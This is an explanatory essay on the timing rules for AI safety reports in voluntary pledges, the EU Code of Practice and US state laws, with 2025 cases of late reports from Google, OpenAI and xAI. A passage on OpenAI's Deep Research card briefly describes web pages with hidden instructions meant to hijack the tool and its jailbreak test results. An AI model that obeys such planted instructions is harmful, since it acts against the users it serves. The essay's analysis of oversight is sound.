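# When AI developers must publish safety documentation: the timing rules in pledges, codes of practice and laws

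## What a safety report is and what a rule about its timing must settle

Companies that develop the most capable AI models usually publish a document about each one, describing what the model can do, how the company tested it and which risks remain. For years they did this out of custom or because they had promised to. A group of companies promised the White House such reports in July 2023, and sixteen companies made a further pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the subject. Both the pledges and the laws raise the question of when the report is due.

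The publication date matters because readers use the report to make decisions. A hospital choosing a model, or a regulator that could ask for changes, can use a report that appears on the day of release. If the report appears five weeks later, the hospital may already have signed its contract. If the developer has let people download the model, nobody can recall the copies.

### Models, compute and releases

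A foundation model is an AI model that learns from a broad body of data and that people can adapt to many different tasks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, uses the term "frontier model" for the most capable foundation models of the day. Its examples from March 2025 include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken. Because the most capable models keep changing, a legal text that uses the term needs a definition stable enough for developers to tell whether it covers a given model.

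Lawmakers have mostly based the threshold on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn its inputs into outputs. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would reach that total in less than twelve days. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the three states.

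Compute is attractive as a measure mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and outsiders cannot easily check it. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds in general "often imperfect but necessary tools". California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a state department to reconsider the law's definition of a frontier model every year and to weigh, among other things, whether anyone besides the developer can verify that a model meets it.

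In everyday language, a model is released when people outside the company can use it. This often happens in stages. A developer may use a new model internally for weeks, give outside testers access, sell access to a few customers, and only then open it to everyone through an app, a programming interface or downloadable weights. Some models don't reach the last stage. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only a restricted release in April 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Legal drafters therefore avoid "release" and use narrower terms, such as "deployment" or "placing on the market".

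### Reports on a model and frameworks for a company

"Safety report" is a general name for a document about one model that describes the tests the developer ran for dangerous abilities, the results, and the safeguards it put in place. Developers call theirs a system card or a model card. The term in the American state laws is transparency report, and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice write a Safety and Security Model Report, or Model Report for short. Beyond the shared core, the contents of these documents differ.

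A safety framework, unlike a safety report, covers the whole company and sets out in advance how the developer will assess and limit severe risks in any model it builds. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. When METR first examined such policies in 2024, every one it studied relied on capability thresholds. These are levels of ability that the developer watches for, such as being able to help someone develop a biological weapon or to automate AI research.

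A framework might commit a company to test whether each new model can help someone make pathogens, and to hold back any model that scores above a set level until stronger safeguards are ready. The safety report then gives one model's score and the decision that followed. People outside the company need the report to learn the score and the framework to tell whether that score should have stopped the release.

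The two documents also have different deadlines. A framework can stay in place for a year while the company releases several models under it, and each of those models needs its own report. Under the Californian law, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days, whereas a report is due with each new frontier model. The two deadlines are easy to confuse. In AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories undertook to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They set no date for reports on models, so a company could meet the Paris deadline and then release a model without a report.

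### Pledges, codes and statutes

A voluntary pledge binds a company only by its own word. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a July 2023 list of voluntary commitments by AI companies, names no authority to check compliance and no penalty for breaking them. The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

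The European Code of Practice is harder to classify. No company has to sign it, but it is tied to the AI Act, which binds every provider (the Act's word for a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name) whether or not that company signs. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter describe the Code, in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must find another way to comply. According to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that demonstrate compliance in other ways.

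A statute applies to everyone who fits its definitions. California lawmakers passed one because, according to its opening findings, developers had made a practice of publishing frameworks but not all of them were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and the public needed "timely and accurate information". If a large developer fails to publish a required document, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

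How exact a rule's timing is depends on its wording, not its legal form. A company could pledge to publish on the day of release, and a legislature could pass a statute with no deadline. The legal form determines who is bound and what consequences they can face.

### The seven parts of a timing rule

The wording of a timing rule has to settle seven things: which models the rule covers, which event starts the duty, how long the developer has, who receives the document, what the document must contain, when the developer must renew it, and what happens if the document is late.

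A hypothetical release shows what each of them is for. A company called Alder finishes a new model and, on 2 March, sells preview access to forty business customers. It opens the model to the public on 16 March and posts a full safety report on 20 April. Most people would call that report late, but whether it breaks a rule depends on how the rule is written. One gap is enough to excuse Alder, even if the rest of the rule is strict.

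A rule must settle which models it covers. If it applies to "frontier models" without defining them, Alder can point to a rival's stronger model and conclude that its own is not at the frontier. That argument would have been reasonable under the 2023 pledge, because where the White House list mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful overall than any already released. A numerical threshold settles the question but excludes models just below it. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train is below the American threshold and well above the European one.

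The starting event determines whether the relevant date is 2 March or 16 March. If the text uses "release" without defining it, Alder can avoid both dates by describing the whole spring as an extended preview and announcing the official release for 20 April, the day the report is ready.

If a duty to publish a report has no deadline, Alder meets it by publishing on 20 April and would also have met it by publishing a year later. Legislators can allow a fixed number of days after deployment or none. The three states allow none and require developers to publish "before, or concurrently with" deployment.

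The recipient matters because a regulator and the public may see a document on different days, or only one of them may see it. If a rule requires Alder to "provide" a report without specifying to whom, Alder could comply by sending a confidential file to a government office on 16 March, and anything it posted in April would be voluntary. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories of the European Code give their Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In California, developers publish the report on a model on their websites, but large developers send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to a state agency, and the public cannot obtain those summaries through public-records requests.

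A rule about timing must settle what the report has to contain, because publishing a report with little in it is probably the easiest way to get around a deadline. If the rule requires only "a report", Alder can meet the deadline by posting a single page on 16 March with the model's name, languages and intended uses, then publish the test results on 20 April. The Californian law requires little more than such a page from smaller developers. Only a large frontier developer (one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year) must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.

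A timing rule must also settle when a changed model needs a new report. Suppose Alder published everything on time in March. In June it trains the model further, making it far better at finding software flaws, but keeps the old name. If the duty covers only new models, the March report still counts, and a new one in September cannot be late because none was due. The state legislatures closed part of this gap by extending the duty to any "substantially modified version" of an existing model, and they left each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides when a change is substantial.

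The rule must also settle the consequence of missing the deadline. If it penalises only a developer that never publishes, Alder avoids any penalty by publishing on 20 April, despite the five-week delay. If there is no penalty of any kind, as with the pledges, critics can accuse Alder of breaking its word, but no authority can act on the accusation.

### Publication lag

Publication lag is the number of days between a model's release and the publication of its safety report. Alder opened its model to the public on 16 March and published its report on 20 April, so the lag is 35 days, or 49 if counted from the preview on 2 March. Comparisons between companies therefore mean little unless they use the same starting event. The lag is zero for a report published on release day and minus seven for one published a week early. Either report would meet the deadline in the state laws.

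Until a model's report is published, its lag can only be given as a minimum. If Alder had still published nothing by 5 December, the correct entry would be "at least 264 days". Leaving the model out of an average would make developers look more punctual than they were. The measure also works only for public documents. When a company delivers a Model Report to the AI Office, outsiders can't calculate the lag unless the company or the Office discloses the date.

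### The instruments, July 2023 to January 2027

A law can take effect more than a year after it is signed, and enforcement can begin later still. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments that brought it close to the Californian law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Californian law took effect on 1 January 2026 and New York's follows a year later, according to the chart in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois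 General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor begin only in 2028.

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Sets a date for model reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | Pledge | No |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Pledge | No, only for the safety framework |
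| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Enacted June 2024; rules apply from 2 August 2025 | Statute | Left to the Code of Practice |
| EU Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | Voluntary code attached to the AI Act | Yes: before placing on the market, to the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | Statute | Yes: before or at deployment, to the public |
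| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 | Statute | Yes: before or at deployment, to the public |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed July 2026; in force 1 January 2027 | Statute | Yes: before or at deployment, to the public |

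## What the 2023 and 2024 pledges said about reports

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. In the sixth, they promised to publish reports on their new models but set no deadline. They also left most of the key terms undefined, so it is hard to show from the text alone that a late report breaks the promise.

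Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined the voluntary White House commitments in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024 after launching Apple Intelligence (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories on what they had made public by the end of 2024.

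### The wording of commitment 6

In commitment 6, the companies promise to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". A company that wanted to avoid writing a report could rely on any of the qualifiers "new", "significant", "public" and "within scope".

Commitments 1 and 6 don't mention updates, so it is unclear whether a model counts as "new" when a company trains an existing model further and keeps the name. Commitment 1, on red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses), covers "all major public releases of new models", so the model itself has to be new. Because of its jumbled word order, commitment 6 can also be read as requiring only a new release, which would include an upgraded version of an old model.

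There is no test for "significant", whether of computing power, number of users or capability, and the company releasing the model decides whether it qualifies. A company could count a smaller, cheaper version of its flagship model as significant because millions of people use it, or as insignificant because it can do less than the flagship.

"Public release" excludes a model that only the developer's own staff use. It probably also excludes the preview that Alder, the hypothetical company in the earlier example, sold to forty business customers on 2 March. Opening the model to everyone on 16 March should count as a public release, whatever Alder called it. But because the term is undefined, Alder could call that stage a public test and announce the release later.

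"Within scope" refers to a separate clause that limits which models the commitments cover, and that clause is the narrowest part of the pledge.

Two members of the team behind Wang and colleagues' study independently scored the sixteen companies on thirty yes-or-no questions drawn from the eight commitments. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, about three-quarters, and the team named ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement. Seven of the thirty questions came from commitment 6. None of them concerns the date of a report, because the researchers took their questions verbatim from the commitments, which give no date for reports.

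### Whether the pledge implies a date

The preamble to the July White House document makes companies responsible for checking that their products are safe "before introducing them to the public". According to the next sentence, this means testing the products, submitting them to outside testers, assessing their risks and making the results public. A critic could argue that companies must therefore publish the results before release, and this is probably the best textual argument for a deadline.

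The July preamble is weak evidence that reports were due before release, because its "before" applies to the safety of the product, and a company can test a product and find it safe without publishing anything. In the fact sheet issued the same day, which the document archive AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies commit to security testing "before their release". The promise of public reports comes later, under a heading about earning trust, and has no date. The list for the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has no preamble, and OpenAI left the preamble out when it republished the July list in *Moving AI governance forward*.

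The purpose of the reports is a better argument for prompt publication. Commitment 6 opens by acknowledging that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use. People start using a model on the day it comes out, so Alder's customers would have gone five weeks without that understanding. Alder also wouldn't have needed the five weeks to gather results, since it must report tests done to judge whether the model was fit to deploy. But this purpose doesn't set a specific deadline, so Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, were right to describe a release without a report as an "apparent violation" of Google's promises.

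The uncertainty also weakens the one legal threat behind the pledge. The law firm Proskauer noted in *Busy Week in AI* (2023) that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to investigate a company that falsely claimed to comply. A company that published late could answer that it had never said it would publish by a particular date.

### What a White House report must contain

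The companies were more specific about contents. Under commitment 6 a report should include:

- the safety evaluations the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities so far as it is responsible to disclose them;
- significant limitations in performance that affect which uses are appropriate;
- a discussion of the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of the adversarial testing that the company used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy.

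In commitment 1, the companies also promise to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in the same reports. A single page with a model's name, languages and intended uses would not be enough. The qualification about dangerous capabilities is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could itself do harm. But it lets the company alone decide what to withhold, and commitment 6 does not require the company to tell readers that something is missing.

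The commitments also do not explicitly connect red-teaming results to decisions about deployment, as Ee and O'Brien observed in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. A company could publish everything on the list without explaining which result, if any, would have led it not to release the model. The later pledge in Seoul addressed this gap by calling for safety frameworks.

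### Models that the White House pledge covers

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier.

Tim Fist, a fellow at the think tank CNAS, pointed out in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments do not apply to systems that are less capable than GPT-4 or equally capable. Read literally, commitment 6 would therefore not require Alder to publish a report if its model only matched the leading model on every test, including tests of whether it could help someone attack a power grid. The leading model's report would not be an adequate substitute, because Alder's safeguards might be much worse.

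How much this matters depends on what "current" means. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4's level, which almost every flagship model since then has exceeded. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine seems to have read the clause roughly this way. It wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the commitments would apply to the next generation of models. If "current" refers to the day of each release, the threshold rises with each new leading model, and only a model that surpasses the leader needs a report. The named examples fit the fixed date better, and a fixed date gives the promise more substance. But a company could defend the moving date, since "industry frontier" ordinarily refers to a moving standard.

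"Overall" is hard to apply on either reading, because one model may write better software than its rival but know less biology, and the clause contains no method for combining the two.

The White House changed the clause for the second group of signatories, whose commitments cover models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company" itself. This made sense for companies such as Cohere or Salesforce, which might never have led the industry and so might never have had to publish a report. Under the new clause, each would have to publish one whenever it publicly released a significant model that beat its own previous best. But the clause compares a release with what the company has *produced*, while the July examples are models that companies had *released*. A developer that keeps a stronger model for internal use could therefore argue that everything weaker is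 out of scope, including a model that leads the market. The September list doesn't show whether the first seven companies moved to the new clause, and OpenAI's copy has the old one.

### Whether the White House pledge has ended

The signatories intend the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but nobody is responsible for announcing when that has happened.

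When the companies signed, regulation looked distant. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and American legislators were not close to a national law, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026. Both deal with risk assessment and documentation for the most capable models. California's law also requires a public report no later than deployment, which is more than the companies promised in 2023. On this view, these rules have ended the pledge.

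One objection is that the parties had federal action in mind. The preamble refers to executive action and bipartisan legislation, and the September announcement, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), calls the commitments a "bridge to government action" and mentions an executive order in preparation. President Biden issued that order and President Trump revoked it, though Wang and colleagues point out that the revocation did not undo the commitments. The clause itself refers to "regulations" without naming a country or level of government, so the objection relies more on context than on wording.

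Another objection is that the pledges and California's law do not cover "substantially the same issues", because the companies also promised to discuss fairness and bias, a different subject from the catastrophic risks the law addresses. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on gaps in AI governance, adds that the law covers reporting but not the authority to deploy. This seems to matter little here, because the White House signatories never gave anyone else authority over deployment either.

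The companies' own statements don't settle the matter. In March 2025 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, noticed that Anthropic had taken the White House commitments off its website. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the removal was unintentional and that "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments", as reported in People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). His reply, made five months before the European rules applied, shows that Anthropic did not think the change of president had released it from the commitments, but doesn't show what it thinks of the Californian law.

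The most workable reading is that each commitment lapses when regulation covers its subject. If all eight had to lapse together, the pledge might never end, because commitment 8 includes support for early cancer detection and it is hard to imagine a regulation requiring that of AI developers. If they lapse separately, California's law has probably replaced commitment 6 for catastrophic-risk reports on the models it covers. The commitment would still apply to fairness and bias, and to models below the law's compute threshold. The dispute makes little difference to when a report is due, because only the law sets a deadline.

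### The G7's Hiroshima code

The G7 leaders agreed a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the policy research group CAIDP. Governments adopted this code, whereas companies had signed the White House list. Organisations can choose whether to endorse the code, and some have adopted it as their own. In November 2024, Anthropic listed it among its voluntary commitments, alongside those made to the White House and in Seoul.

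Action 3 of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* closely follows commitment 6. Organisations should publish "transparency reports", the name that California later used, for "all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". Action 3 omits the word "public", so a release to a few selected customers could count. It also omits the scope clause. The code defines "advanced AI systems" as the most advanced ones, including foundation models, but has no rule for deciding which systems qualify.

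There are again four suggested contents: details of evaluations, capacities and significant limitations, effects on safety and society, and the results of red-teaming. The G7 added human rights and privacy to the risks that a report should discuss. It introduced the list with "for example", so every item is optional. The red-teaming results are those used to judge a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage", which comes before the deployment mentioned in the American text.

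The G7 code sets no deadline for a first report. As in the White House documents, the word "before" applies to testing, which organisations should carry out at several checkpoints, particularly before deployment and placement on the market. The G7 added that reports should be "kept up-to-date", which the White House signatories never agreed to do. The code sets no interval for updates, but a developer that left its March report unchanged after a major upgrade in June would be departing from it.

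The G7 meant the code to guide companies while governments worked out more lasting rules, and it promised tools for monitoring. One of these is the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which opened in February 2025 and received 25 reports in its first round. Organisations use it to describe how they manage risk. These reports differ from the ones in Action 3, because a company can file one with the OECD without having published anything about its latest model.

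### The one date in the Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine of the sixteen original signatories had already signed the White House commitments in 2023, seven in July and two, Cohere and IBM, in September. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

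The only date these companies accepted was the Paris summit, the deadline for publishing their safety frameworks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* confirms that developers that had not already published a framework were to do so before the summit opened. The four late signatories joined only the week before. The fixed date let outsiders count the companies that missed it, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had still not published a framework.

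Nobody can make the same count for reports on models. In a separate paragraph, the signatories affirm a set of "current best practices" that reproduces the headings of the eight White House commitments almost word for word, including public reporting of capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. The paragraph omits the sentence that tied a report to each significant release, along with the four items a report should include, so a company could argue that it satisfies the Seoul wording by publishing something about its models from time to time. The signatories listed the practices they meant without mentioning publication on release day, which weakens any argument that "best practice" implies it.

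The numbered paragraphs have the same split between testing and publishing. Under paragraph I, companies assess risks at stages that include "before deploying" a model. Paragraph VII requires them to be publicly transparent about how they carried out paragraphs I to VI, but sets no date. After Google published a report almost a month late, the campaign group PauseAI reviewed the text clause by clause and concluded that Google had violated the "spirit" of paragraph I. It alleged an explicit violation only of paragraph VIII, under which companies explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in their risk assessments. Google DeepMind maintained that it was fulfilling its Seoul commitments, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The wording supports Google DeepMind's position only on the timing of publication.

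Paragraph VII also lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company decides whether either exception applies. It should still share more detailed information with trusted actors such as its home government, "as appropriate". The exceptions concern what to publish, not when, but they could easily cause delay. For example, a developer that had found a weakness in its safeguards might reasonably wait until it had fixed the weakness before describing it. The sentence on reporting capabilities has no exceptions.

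In the AGORA copy of the text, the signatories also accept that their approaches may change, provided they explain the changes publicly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts such one-sided revision among the weaknesses of voluntary commitments. Unlike the American text, the Seoul text has no expiry clause, so a new statute does not end it automatically. In July 2026, when California's law was already in force, Anthropic's website still linked its system cards to the Seoul and Hiroshima commitments.

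### "More powerful than" and "match or exceed"

In Seoul the companies defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The word "match" closes the gap that Fist found in the White House clause, because it covers a newcomer whose model only equals the leader's. The Seoul definition is narrower in one respect. It excludes specialised image generators because they are not general-purpose, whereas the July White House clause names DALL-E 2 and so could cover them.

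The table applies the three definitions to a general-purpose model, taking "current" to mean the day of its release.

| The new model is ... | White House, July 2023 | White House, September 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| more powerful than every released model | Covered | Covered, unless its developer has already produced a stronger one | Covered |
| level with a rival's leading model, and its developer's best so far | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
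| behind the leader, but its developer's best so far | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| level with its developer's own leading model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Neither the July nor the Seoul wording covers a model slightly less capable than the leading one, even if it is far more capable than any model on the market a year earlier. Its developer can also dispute the comparison, since neither text contains a test for comparing models.

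## How developers acted on the pledges before any law applied

In the first seven months of 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a prominent model without a safety report. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after releasing the model, OpenAI published its report on Deep Research after 23 days, and xAI published its report on Grok 4 probably after 42. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 and said it would not write a report on it. All four releases came before 2 August 2025, when the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply, so critics could appeal only to the pledges and to custom.

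Developers still often followed the custom of publishing a safety report on the day of release. OpenAI did so on 27 February for GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI (2025) called that release a "research preview", and again on 16 April for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. In late March the newsletter Transformer contrasted Google's silence with the practice of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. These examples can't show how often developers published on time, because journalists mostly wrote about the releases that lacked a report. AI safety researchers criticised one prompt report, Meta's model card for Llama 4, as too short and lacking in detail.

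| Model | Release in 2025 | Safety report | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February, to Pro subscribers | 25 February | 23 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 27 February, as a "research preview" | 27 February | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March, as "experimental" | 16 April; fuller version 28 April | 22; 34 for the fuller version |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | None planned | No report |
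| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 16 April | 16 April | 0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | Dated 20 August | 42, if xAI published it that day |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

On 25 March Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to developers in AI Studio and to paying subscribers of its Gemini app. In the launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu (2025), called it the company's most intelligent model and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days Google had given it to all of the app's free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

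A Google spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the report had to wait because the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google releases such models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them, then publishes a model card at the production launch. Doshi added that Google had already run its safety tests.

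The card appeared on 16 April, when Google relabelled the model a "preview". That was earlier than Doshi's explanation required. But its section on safety tests was brief, and Google wrote in the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". On 28 April it added a 17-page document with specific evaluations, which found significant though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. A longer technical report followed in late June.

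Critics thought Google had broken its word in March. Transformer argued that Google owed a report under the White House scope clause, because a model that Google itself described as state of the art must be more powerful than the industry frontier. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suspected that Google hadn't finished testing, or that it now held back results until a model reached all its users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

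The White House text supports the critics' view that Google should have published a report for the March release. Commitment 6 covers new significant public releases and has no exception for experiments. A release to hundreds of millions of people is public whatever its label, and the launch post called the model Google's "first 2.5 release". Even on the narrowest reading of the clause, which covers only models that beat every rival available that day, the benchmark claims put the model within scope.

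The experimental label is also a weak explanation for the missing model card. *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, a retelling of TechCrunch's April article, notes that Google had no card for Gemini 2.0 Flash either, although that model was already generally available.

Commitment 6 sets no date, so Google's lag of 22 days, or even 34, didn't breach its wording. But the delay fits poorly with the commitment's purpose of informing users. If Doshi was right that the tests were complete, Google could have told users the results in March.

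### The letter from UK parliamentarians

The dispute continued after Google published the missing card. On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Press reports counted 60 signatories, and the web page for PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, from both Houses of Parliament and the devolved legislatures. The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust", citing the Seoul commitments, which the British government had helped to arrange.

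The signatories asked Google to define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model, to publish a timeline for its future safety reports, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of their testing. They rejected the "experimental" label because, they argued, a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

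That definition is sensible, and the Seoul text gives no other. But it doesn't prove that publication was late, because the words "before deploying", which the letter quotes, apply to testing and not to publication. The letter also slightly overstates the delay when it says the first card came "a month later".

The signatories' main complaint, about outside testers, was better founded. Paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments requires companies to explain what part outsiders play. In April Google did not answer Nolan and Kahn's questions about government testing, and its update of 28 April mentioned external testers without naming them. Google did not name them until August, 157 days after the release, when a spokesperson told TIME that the model had gone to the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, and to the private testers Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The Institute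 had received it only after the release.

Paragraph VIII has no deadline, so Google could still say that it had eventually given its explanation. Two of the letter's three requests to Google were for a definition of deployment and a timetable, both of which the companies had left out in Seoul.

### Deep Research and the $200 subscription

OpenAI had made a similar argument in February, based on the price of access rather than an "experimental" label. Deep Research is an agent that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a cited report. OpenAI launched it on 2 February for ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month and could send it 100 queries. It did not publish a system card with the launch, although it had published one for o3-mini, a smaller model, two days earlier.

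The next day, OpenAI updated *Introducing deep research* (2025) to promise a system card "when we widen access to Plus users", who pay $20 a month. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated 25 February, and Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*, recorded that Plus users got the tool the same day. The card therefore came out 23 days after the first sale, on the same day that access widened. TIME gave the delay as 22 days, one fewer than OpenAI's dates give.

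The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asked OpenAI for its reasoning and reported the answer in *We're in Deep Research*. OpenAI said it tested a model before even a limited release, but considered itself obliged to share safety information only once the model reached Plus users, free users or developers using its programming interface. Mowshowitz thought this violated the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments, because anyone could pay $200 a month for access. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, accepted the value of releasing models in stages but objected that this "doesn't mean 'anything goes as long as it's 200/month'".

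The White House wording again supports the critics' view that a report was due. Commitment 6 doesn't mention price. The preview that the hypothetical company Alder sold to forty business customers was arguably private because Alder chose the buyers, whereas OpenAI didn't choose its Pro subscribers. Deep Research was at first unavailable in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, but it was on general sale in the United States, which makes it public in the ordinary sense of the word.

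OpenAI would have had difficulty arguing that Deep Research was a product and not a new model. The tool ran on an early version of o3, which the company had not yet released. It scored 26.6 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, compared with 9.1 per cent for OpenAI's earlier o1, although Deep Research had the advantage of browsing the web during the test. It was also the first model that OpenAI had rated as a medium risk in cybersecurity. In any case, the heading of commitment 6 refers to "model or system capabilities".

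OpenAI had missed no deadline, and it had a better reason than Google for some delay. According to the system card, it used the weeks before the wider release for further human and automated testing. But it had finished the main risk evaluations before launch, so it could have published those on 2 February and added the rest later.

The card's findings would have been of some use to early subscribers. On a set of the hardest attacks that testers had devised against o3-mini, Deep Research gave safe answers only half the time, compared with 62 per cent for o1. The card also described what happens when a web page contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the tool. OpenAI's added safeguards cut the success rate of such attacks to a few per cent at most, but the company warned that real attacks would sometimes be more advanced than its tests. That warning was of practical use because the tool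 reads web pages on the user's behalf, but Pro subscribers had access to the tool for 23 days before OpenAI published the warning.

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April and argued that it owed no safety report for the model at any stage. A spokesperson said the company would not issue a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). The company pointed out that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

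Critics answered by comparing GPT-4.1 with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as substantially better at building websites, and reported that paid graders preferred its sites 80 per cent of the time. Kahn and Nolan noted that OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4o had found certain risks, though below the level at which the company would have withheld the model. Without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the more capable GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

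This is a good argument for publishing a report, but a weaker one for the claim that the pledges required it. The Seoul commitments cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and a model could improve on GPT-4o without matching the leading models of April 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been available for three weeks when GPT-4.1 was released. If OpenAI's description of GPT-4.1 was accurate, the Seoul commitments did not cover the model.

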